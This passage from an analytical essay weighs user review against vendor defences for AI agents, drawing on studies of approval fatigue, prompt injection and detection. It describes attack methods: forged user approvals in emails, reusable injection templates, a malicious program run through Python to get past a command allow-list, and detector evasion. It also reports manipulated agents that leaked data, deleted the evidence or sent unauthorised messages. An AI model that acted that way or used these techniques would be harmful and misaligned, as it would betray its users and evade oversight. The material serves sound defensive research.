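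In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people cope with such attacks. They recruited 26 people through a university mailing list and told them they were evaluating helper applications for the Apple Vision Pro, a mixed reality headset. Each application helped with a task but also displayed deceptive virtual content.

| Task | What the attack led people to do | People affected, out of 26 |
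|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Touch a virtual block, which started an advertisement | 26, of whom 22 mistook a virtual block for a real one at least once |
| Tidying a desk | Abandon part of the task because an object was disguised | 22 for a bin, 17 for a cup, 7 for a tray |
| Shopping | Let virtual markings influence a choice between identical products | 22 or 23, depending on the product |
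| Walking between tables | Go around a virtual obstacle | 23, of whom 3 believed it was real |

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 100%, but these count everyone who changed their behaviour, whether or not they were deceived. Of the 23 people who walked around an obstacle, 20 knew it was virtual. One of them said it might be hiding something real, which is a sensible reason to take a short detour. The shopping result is more troubling because many people recognised the markings as virtual and still let them influence their choice, although no real money was at stake.

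No participant at first blamed an attacker for the unexpected advertisements. In most of the explanations that Wang and colleagues list, participants took the advertisements for a software bug or part of the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that the cover story may have encouraged these explanations. But ordinary users do not expect an attack either, and someone who blames a bug is likely to keep using the application.

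Participants rated the shopping and walking attacks as more plausible than the other two, at about 5.5 out of 7 on average against 4.3. They also found those two tasks less demanding. The ratings support the conclusion that an attack can change most people's behaviour while the headset seems to be working well. The results don't support Wang and colleagues' broader conclusion that the most successful attacks were also the hardest to detect, because the attacks' success rates are too close together and the block attack, which affected all 26 people, was among the less plausible ones.

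Eight developers discounted attacks because they thought attackers had little motive to spoil a user's experience, and one told Cai and colleagues that "you can't earn money from it". However, attackers could earn money from forced advertisements and biased shopping. Five developers doubted that attackers would have the technical skill for attacks such as those on perception or input. Wang and colleagues built their attacks with the headset's standard programming tools, but they positioned the fake blocks by hand and did not show how an attacker would take over an application.

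People might do better if they knew an attack was possible. In *Just stop doing everything for now!*, Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues (2025) told participants to watch for one and showed them definitions of common cyberattacks beforehand. Twenty students wearing Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headsets worked in pairs, from separate rooms, to assemble a picture of a rocket from virtual pieces. Each pair did the task once without an attack and once under each of two attacks. One attack, which resembled a known trick on ordinary computers, made the wrong piece move. The other, which was specific to headsets, used an invisible barrier to stop people selecting pieces from a distance.

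About 70% of participants reported an attack when the wrong piece moved, but fewer than half did when the barrier was in place. In the round without an attack, 30% still reported one because the headset had misread their hand gestures. The reporting rate with the barrier was therefore less than 20 percentage points above the false alarm rate. These figures are rough because there were only 20 participants, and the students had at most limited experience of mixed reality.

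Participants often blamed the technology, themselves or their partner. One participant found that a finished part of the picture had changed and told their partner, who had not touched it, to "just stop doing everything for now". Many people got past the invisible barrier by moving closer and grabbing the pieces directly, but only one reported doing so. Sajid and colleagues point out that such a workaround solves the immediate problem but leaves people in a compromised system without knowing it.

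The false alarms are also a problem for the headset argument. A wearer who took off the headset whenever something seemed wrong would often be reacting to a misread gesture, and would probably soon stop bothering. Constant checking is also tiring. One participant in the Vision Pro study said that trying to tell real objects from virtual ones quickly led to fatigue.

Wang and colleagues propose that the headset's software should record whether each object comes from the room or from an application, and let wearers switch to a view without application content. Wearers would still have to think of using this view, but they would no longer have to judge by eye where an object came from. Only the company that controls the headset's software could build this feature, so neither wearers nor the application developers Cai and colleagues interviewed could provide it on their own.

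## How often do people catch a manipulated action?

The premise of the incentive explanation is that users are poor at catching manipulated actions. The two headset experiments suggest this is true, but they had only 46 participants in total. Studies of AI agents are larger and more relevant, and many are about coding agents.

### Anthropic's tester experiment

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one confirmation prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

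The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that it let through. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both. Adding a human check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

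Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts, would be expected to produce this pattern. But Anthropic does not say how the research firm chose when to make the change, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, which could explain some of the fall.

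The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command could not harm their own files. Developers protecting their own work might well catch more than 13.6%. But the commands were overtly dangerous, and an attacker would try to make a command look routine, which would probably make it harder to catch. The experiment cannot show which of these effects is larger.

Anthropic published the result when it announced that automatic checking would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The result also compares the classifier with typical users, not careful ones. Anthropic wrote in an earlier article that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

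A browser game gives a rough idea of how much more often people miss a harmful command when it is disguised. Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses about 409,000 of their decisions. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. They missed three other commands, which ran a script with a familiar name and harmful contents, 52.5% of the time. The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt, but many players seem not to have read them. Players missed 28.4% of the remaining commands that would have leaked data or run hostile code.

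### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but infers from the high rate that many users click without reading. The tester experiment is stronger evidence for this, because the experimenters knew which command the testers should have refused.

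Many users also reduce the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. About 5% of users let every command run without approval. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general programming tool such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. OpenAI found similar Python rules among a sizable minority of internal users of its coding agent, Codex.

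*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports, 105 of which involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice.

Users who switch off approval prompts may still be paying attention. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been following the work as a whole instead of judging each command.

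### Experiments with manipulated agents

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real attack than Anthropic's experiment, in which no attacker had steered the agent. The researchers manipulated an agent, recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three tasks to complete with it. The study's nine tasks included choosing a job candidate, booking travel and answering email. In the email task, the agent leaked private information and deleted the evidence.

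After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when output looked suspicious | 25% |

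Even when an alert interrupted them, three-quarters of participants reported nothing unusual. Among those who saw only the notice at the start, 2.7% described the attack correctly. Some participants who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected, and trusted it more.

These rates depend on what people remembered and chose to mention, and most of the tasks ended in a biased answer, not an action that needed approval. Li and colleagues also report group sizes inconsistently, with about 100 people for each warning in their methods section but 183, 60 and 60 in their results. The differences between the warnings are therefore less certain than the general finding that most people noticed nothing.

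People do better when they are looking for faults, but by less than they think. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, and the instructions warned that passing those tests did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

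Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Li and colleagues found no advantage for experts, and argue that expertise makes people more vulnerable to a manipulated agent. Their evidence for this is thin, because with the single notice, 6.8% of technical experts spotted something, against 9.6% of other participants. A safer reading is that knowing how to program helps people find bugs, but may not help them notice that someone has steered the agent.

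### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether watching a browsing agent helps people avoid deception. The study had 22 participants and 16 websites. Each site contained one deceptive design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. They could pause the recording or skip ahead to show that they disagreed.

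Tang and colleagues' table shows that supervision improved results in 10 of the 16 tasks, made no difference in four and worsened results in two, although they say it improved results in 14. Averaged over all the tasks, people avoided the deception 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the ticked box but fell from 40% to 25% for a site that misled people into thinking they had to register.

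Overall, supervised runs therefore went better than people doing the tasks themselves, but much of the improvement came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 deceptions and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervised runs avoided the deception 98% of the time on average in those 11 tasks, but only 54% of the time in the five where Operator had asked the user. These averages are rough, because each task had only about 11 people per condition, but they suggest that the human check was weakest in the tasks where the outcome depended on it.

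Participants also noticed deceptive design less often when supervising an agent. They reported seeing none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices, and eight said they switched between its written plan and its actions on screen and often missed actions as a result.

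Deceptive designs differ from prompt injections because they usually target people and may catch an agent by accident, but they show that people and agents can share weaknesses. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) added deceptive designs to 55 real websites and tested 29 people and five agents separately. Both groups avoided preselected options, tricky wording and hidden information less than half the time. A user's review of an agent's actions adds little protection if the user misses the same manipulations as the agent.

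### Why attention fails

The simplest explanation for approval fatigue is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs of it in open-source software projects, where volunteers and staff review code that AI agents submit. As reviewers gained experience with such code, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments on the agents' code while submissions waited longer in the queue. Yu and colleagues think this pattern fits habituation under a growing workload better than it fits justified trust in improved agents.

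Dangerous actions are also rare, and people are bad at finding things they seldom encounter. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images similar to baggage scans missed a far larger share of targets when targets were rare. In the browser game, about 34% of commands were threats and players knew to expect them. This probably helps explain why they caught 88% of the obviously destructive ones, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a whole session, caught it 13.6% of the time. The two groups saw different commands in different conditions, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

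Being alert to every command also leads people to refuse safe ones. Players refused a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while refusing at most a fifth of the safe commands.

Trust in automation makes the problem worse, because users have good reason to check an agent less when it is usually right. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described examining an AI tool's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A recent failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In the team's experiment, participants caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

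Browser makers ran into similar problems over a decade ago. In a 2013 study by Akhawe and Felt, cited in Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that it could not verify a connection was secure. Design and context clearly made a difference, because users in the same study clicked through only about a third of Firefox's warnings of this kind, and between a tenth and a quarter of the two browsers' warnings about malware and phishing.

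Google later redesigned Chrome's warning to steer people towards the safer choice, making going back the prominent option and requiring an extra step to continue. In a field test that Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported in 2015, the share of people who turned back rose by more than 20 percentage points, even though people still did not understand the warning well.

This remedy is harder to apply to an agent's prompts. Someone who turns back from a suspicious website can usually go elsewhere, but refusing an agent's command often stops work that the user wanted. Nearly all the commands are legitimate, so steering users towards refusal would mostly block useful actions.

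### When ignoring a prompt is rational

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Few users suffer the loss that a piece of advice is meant to prevent, but everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day. If that time is worth more than the losses avoided, users as a group are better off ignoring the advice. Herley's examples included browser warnings about unverified connections, nearly all of which were false alarms. The people who write the advice don't lose this time themselves, so users' effort is an externality.

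The same reasoning applies to confirmation prompts. Suppose a developer sees 100 prompts a day, which is within the range Anthropic describes, and spends 10 extra seconds reading each one, on 220 working days a year:

100 × 10 seconds × 220 = 220,000 seconds, or about 61 hours.

At $50 an hour, this reading costs roughly $3,060 a year. If it catches half of manipulated actions, it saves money only when the expected yearly loss from all such actions exceeds $3,060 ÷ 0.5, or about $6,100.

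The assumption that careful reading catches half of manipulated actions may be too optimistic. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. If users who click through without much thought already stop 13.6% of manipulated actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, careful reading adds only 36.4 percentage points, and the threshold rises to about $8,400.

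Whether reading every prompt is worthwhile depends mainly on what the agent can access. A developer with a hobby project and no customer data is unlikely to face an expected loss of $6,100 a year. For someone whose agent can alter a company's live systems, a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss is an expected loss of $10,000 a year, which would justify reading every prompt. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

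The calculation combines the developer's costs and benefits with the employer's. An employed developer may lose nothing when an attack succeeds, but feels the pressure to finish work on time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) makes the related point that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust in the agent.

### Why plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rate that high is hard to explain unless many users read the plans. However, these rates do not measure how often people catch attacks, because a user might reject a safe plan if the agent misunderstood the task or if they prefer another approach.

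A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in terms of what the user asked for. The user also usually sees it before the agent has done much, when changing course is easy. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers did much of their oversight early, by setting limits and planning the work with the agent.

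In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around plans, but these strategies did not help people as much with stopping a problematic action once it was visible.

This limit matters for prompt injection because the planted text often reaches the agent after the user has approved the plan. An employee could approve a plan to pay Contoso's invoice before the agent opens the document containing the false account number. The plan would help only if the vendor's software held the agent to it, for example by blocking payment to any account not named in the plan.

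Prompts during the work can still help if they are rare and the user can check them quickly. In the study by Li and colleagues, interrupting alerts helped most where mistakes were easy to verify. For a cover letter, 6.3% of people noticed something with the single notice and 40% did with interrupting alerts. For travel bookings, which required detailed comparison, the share rose only from 7.9% to 15%. For the altered invoice, a prompt could show the new account number beside the one the company paid last time and point out the difference.

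Fewer prompts would also change Herley's calculation. If the developer saw five prompts a day instead of 100 and spent a full minute on each, reading them would take about 18 hours a year and cost roughly $920. At the same catch rate of one half, reading them would be worth the cost once the expected loss exceeded about $1,830, provided those five prompts covered nearly all the dangerous actions. The vendor would have to choose the right five, because its software would need to separate risky actions from routine ones before the user saw any of them.

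## Can the vendor prevent the harm more cheaply than the user?

The incentive explanation holds only if vendors can prevent manipulated actions more cheaply than users can. In the earlier model of vendor care and user effort, the vendor's defence cost $3 per user and removed 80% of the loss, but those figures were illustrative. Measurements from 2026 suggest that large vendors can stop most known attacks at little cost to each user. Recognising other attacks requires knowing whether the user wanted the action, and the vendor often has no way to find out.

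### What each side knows

A vendor can observe attacks on all its users, whereas one user may never encounter any. This is a large advantage because attackers reuse what works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 AI models. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the models. A vendor that learned to block it could protect every customer with one update. The organisers gave AI companies the attacks on their own models, but ordinary users have no comparable source.

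Vendors can also spread fixed costs across their users. A company that spends $30 million a year on defence and has 10 million users spends $3 per user. The same programme would cost $300 per user at a company with 100,000 users. A small vendor can avoid much of this cost by building its agent on a larger company's model, but it still has to decide what the agent may access.

Users know what they asked for and why. In the invoice case, the employee knows that the company means to pay Contoso but probably doesn't remember Contoso's account number, which is in the company's payment records. Unless someone connects the agent to those records, neither the vendor's knowledge of attacks nor the employee's knowledge of the task is enough to catch the altered number.

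### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, an automated attacker writes injections and the vendor trains the model to complete the user's task without following them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injection attacks resisted in the company's own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a 94% drop in failures. OpenAI also used a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a 69% drop. The two tests measure different things, but the smaller gain on the outside test is unsurprising because OpenAI's own tests use the same kind of automated attacker as its training.

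Anthropic has reported similar progress. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Google's models also seem to have become hard to attack. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only one it knows of with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

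The competition gives a better idea of what determined people can do, although companies have since replaced many of the models. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to contain no clue of this, so a user who read only the reply would have had no reason to suspect anything.

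Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are per attempt, and attackers can try again. At least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the results, and for every model the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average, and could make them by emailing 200 people once each. Each recipient would see only one odd message, but the vendor could notice 200 similar ones.

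Repeated attempts help attackers more against some kinds of agent than others. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Training can also make a model worse. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared an open model from Meta with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection. The user asked only for a summary of some email, which falsely claimed that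 the assistant had permission to reply. The original model replied 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. SecAlign also reported fewer suspicious messages. In another test, it flagged 54.6% of injections, while the original flagged 89.8%.

This is one pair of models, and the results for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 show that training can help a great deal. But progress may not be steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had disclosed this beneath a reassuring headline. Few users could detect such a decline themselves.

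Training the model is the least demanding defence for users. The vendor pays for it before release, and it adds no prompts and need not slow the agent down.

### Screening what the agent reads

Vendors can also check web pages, files and messages for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. Claude Code does this automatically and adds a warning for the model if it finds something suspicious. The agent still receives the material, so a false alarm does little damage, but the warning only helps if the model heeds it.

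Simple filters achieve little. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested security features in six coding agents, all running on the same model, GLM-5.2. They ran each task ten times with a feature on and ten times with it off, then used automatic checks to measure how much of the attack succeeded and how much of the legitimate work was done. They could test an injection filter this way in only one agent, gptme. The filter looks for typical injection phrases. The attack succeeded on 16 of 60 checks with the filter off and 14 of 60 with it on.

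Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a trained filter from Meta, on 8,400 business emails. Half contained a clause claiming authority that the user had not granted, and the other half were the same apart from that clause. A filter's score was the chance that it would rate a random email with the claim as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59.

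This was a hard test for a filter that reads only the email. The emails contained none of the usual signs of an injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a false claim of permission can read exactly like a true one. But OpenAI has found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble ordinary correspondence, so this weakness in the filter is likely to matter in practice.

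### Checking each action

An action classifier checks whether the user would want an action, so it can stop a harmful one even if the text behind it looked harmless. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' work. Adding the slower second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and from 6.6% to 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic accepted these extra misses in return for fewer interruptions.

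Vendors can improve a classifier by having outsiders attack it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had held back. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so this is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

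Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In July 2026, a company called Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have consequences such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with the classifier (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | None of 720 for any model |
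| Claude Code with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with automatic review (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Codex with full access (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

The perfect score for Claude Code is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. If the average of 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models had already resisted nearly every attack. The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review works, because the review stopped 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

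The test was also less severe than 720 attempts might suggest, because it repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, which gives less information than 720 different scenarios would. If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample, attacks could still work in about 4% of similar scenarios even though none succeeded in the test. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to the classifier. The results are also out of date for OpenAI, which has since updated its automatic review and replaced GPT-5.6 Sol.

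Zhu and colleagues provide independent evidence with a weaker underlying model. When the agents approved everything automatically, 95.6% of attack checks succeeded. When a second AI model reviewed the agents' permission requests, that figure fell to 29.2%, but the share of legitimate work completed also fell, from 95.4% to 77.1%. The reviewer's effect varied widely between agents. In Gemini CLI, attack success fell from 100% to 3.3% with almost no loss of legitimate work, while in Codex it fell only from 96.7% to 81.7%, possibly because a reviewer can stop only the actions that an agent submits for permission.

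Classifiers seem to place little burden on users. Anthropic's classifier uses slightly more computing for each action it checks, and the company has not charged subscribers for this since August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, interactive sessions on every plan started with automatic review. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, in which the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The agent turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic reports that business customers' employees who use automatic review complete about 25% more code changes, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

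### Sandboxes and limits on access

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much protection restrictions on an agent provide, and how much useful work they prevent.

| Restriction | Attack success, off → on | Work completed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| No network access, or approved sites only | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
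| List of blocked commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on which files the agent can use | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

Each restriction was tested on different tasks and attacks, so the rows show the effect of each one but do not rank them. Blocking the network stopped nearly every attack in its row, and almost all the lost work came from steps that needed the network. In one task, the agent had to install a software package from an online source, and the installation secretly sent data to the attacker, so blocking the network prevented both the installation and the leak.

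Lists of commands interfered less with the agents' work. Blocking dangerous commands improved the work, partly because some attacks had spoiled the agents' reports by copying secret keys into them. But a list of allowed commands is easy to get around if it includes a general-purpose tool. In one run, an agent could not start a malicious program directly, so it ran the program through Python, which the list allowed.

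Similar features can also work very differently across products, in ways a buyer could hardly guess by comparing them. Limiting access to files cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code.

The vendor writes the software, but much of the burden of these restrictions falls on users, who have to set up protections that could then work without their attention. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding agents for ten security-related features and confirmed 205 of the 400 possible combinations. About half of these were off until the user turned them on, though one of the ten features is automatic approval, which is safer off. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

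Users who do write rules may not get the protection they expect. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written for Claude Code in ordinary language, and estimated that the tool's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of them. Checks by human reviewers suggest that the true share is lower. A permission rule can block a command or a file, but it cannot enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the committed files contain.

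### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

A more ambitious approach is to design the agent so that outside text cannot change its plan. One part of the agent plans the steps from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted material and returns only the information the plan needs. In the invoice case, the plan would be to find the amount and the account number, then pay Contoso. A planted instruction to forward the company's email as well would have no effect, because the plan has no such step.

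Separation alone would not stop the altered account number, because an account number is the kind of information the plan asks for. The vendor would also need a safeguard such as the list of approved accounts, which would block the fraud. But if Contoso had really changed banks, the list would also block the genuine payment until someone updated it.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because the attacks that beat the most resistant model in their competition also worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model they tried. This suggests that the models share a weakness, which training each one separately may not remove.

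Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separation would make agents much less useful. Their example is an email in which someone requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. An agent that can never act on such statements will ignore real approvals along with false ones. They do not measure how often this would happen. The loss of usefulness is probably small for an agent that does the same few tasks every day and large for one that handles a manager's correspondence.

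### What the user delegated

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that agents may always be open to injection, because the same request can be legitimate or not depending on what the user delegated. Suppose an email asks the user's assistant to confirm that a contract has arrived. The assistant should reply if the user told it to confirm receipt of finished contracts, but not if the user asked only for a summary of the day's mail, and nothing in the email distinguishes the two cases.

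The proof compares a situation in which an action is appropriate with one in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. The agent has exactly the same information in both, so it must act with the same probability, p. Its chance of carrying out the attack is p, and its chance of refusing the legitimate request is 1 − p. These add up to 1 whatever the vendor does, so an agent that refuses 90% of such attacks also refuses 90% of the legitimate requests that look the same.

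The best value of p depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose 1% of emails announcing a supplier's new account number are fraudulent, a fraudulent payment loses $1,000, and delaying a genuine one costs $5. Always paying would cost an average of $10 per email, and always refusing would cost $4.95, so refusing is better. If a delay cost $20, refusing would cost $19.80 and paying would be better. The customer is more likely than the vendor to know these amounts.

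The proof does not show that such pairs of situations will always exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify, such as by checking records or asking the user. A phone call to Contoso would settle whether it had changed banks. The argument therefore applies only to claims that the agent cannot reasonably check, a narrower conclusion than their title suggests.

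Their experiments show how well attackers can exploit this uncertainty. An AI model wrote emails designed to make an assistant reply without the user's permission, revising them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for emails it had not revised. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user.

A vendor can help defend against forged messages because its software has access to what the user typed. Anthropic's classifier does not receive the emails an agent reads, so a forged approval in an email would never reach it. A real approval that a manager sent by email would not reach it either, so the classifier might block an action the company wanted. The experiment did not include such a classifier, and the 96.7% measures the weakness of the model alone.

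Consent is difficult to judge even without an attacker. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not mean that it can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

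Users can supply some of the missing information by stating limits in advance. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email combined a request the assistant was allowed to carry out with one that required writing to someone outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user added an instruction that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Writing one sentence at the start takes far less effort than checking every action, but users have to think of the right sentence, and people often delegate in vague terms.

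The vendor can also write a standard policy on when the agent must ask. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A policy requiring approval for actions such as purchases reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model did slightly better without the policy than the older one did with it, so improving the model can prevent some of the harm that once required confirmation prompts. The figures don't measure how well real users would respond to requests for approval.

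### When attacks are rare

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose attackers hijack 1 session in 10,000. A detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million sessions:

- attackers hijack 100, of which the detector catches 95;
- the other 999,900 are clean, and 9,999 of them produce false alarms.

With 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, only 0.94% of alerts are real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or roughly 1 clean session in 10,500.

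In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured this problem in detectors that review records of agents' actions. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases in the earlier evaluations they examined, which makes detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. They calculated that if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of alerts from one detector they trained would be real. The figure was 9.6% for a publicly released monitor running on an open AI model. With a stronger model, the monitor reached 32% on the same set of tests but only 5.4% on another. If attackers hijacked 0.1% of sessions, only 0.4% of the trained detector's alerts would be real.

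These detectors would also be easy to evade. When Abbasi and colleagues changed one superficial feature of the planted text, the share of attacks the trained detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still have fooled the agent.

False alarms affect users and vendors differently. In the example with 1 hijacking in 10,000 sessions, someone who runs ten sessions a day on 220 days a year would get about 22 false alarms a year and one real alert roughly every five years, and would soon learn to dismiss the alerts. A vendor handling a million sessions a day would receive 95 real alerts daily among 9,999 false ones, and could look for patterns, such as many alerts from agents that had read the same web page. That would require access to records that some customers would rather keep private.

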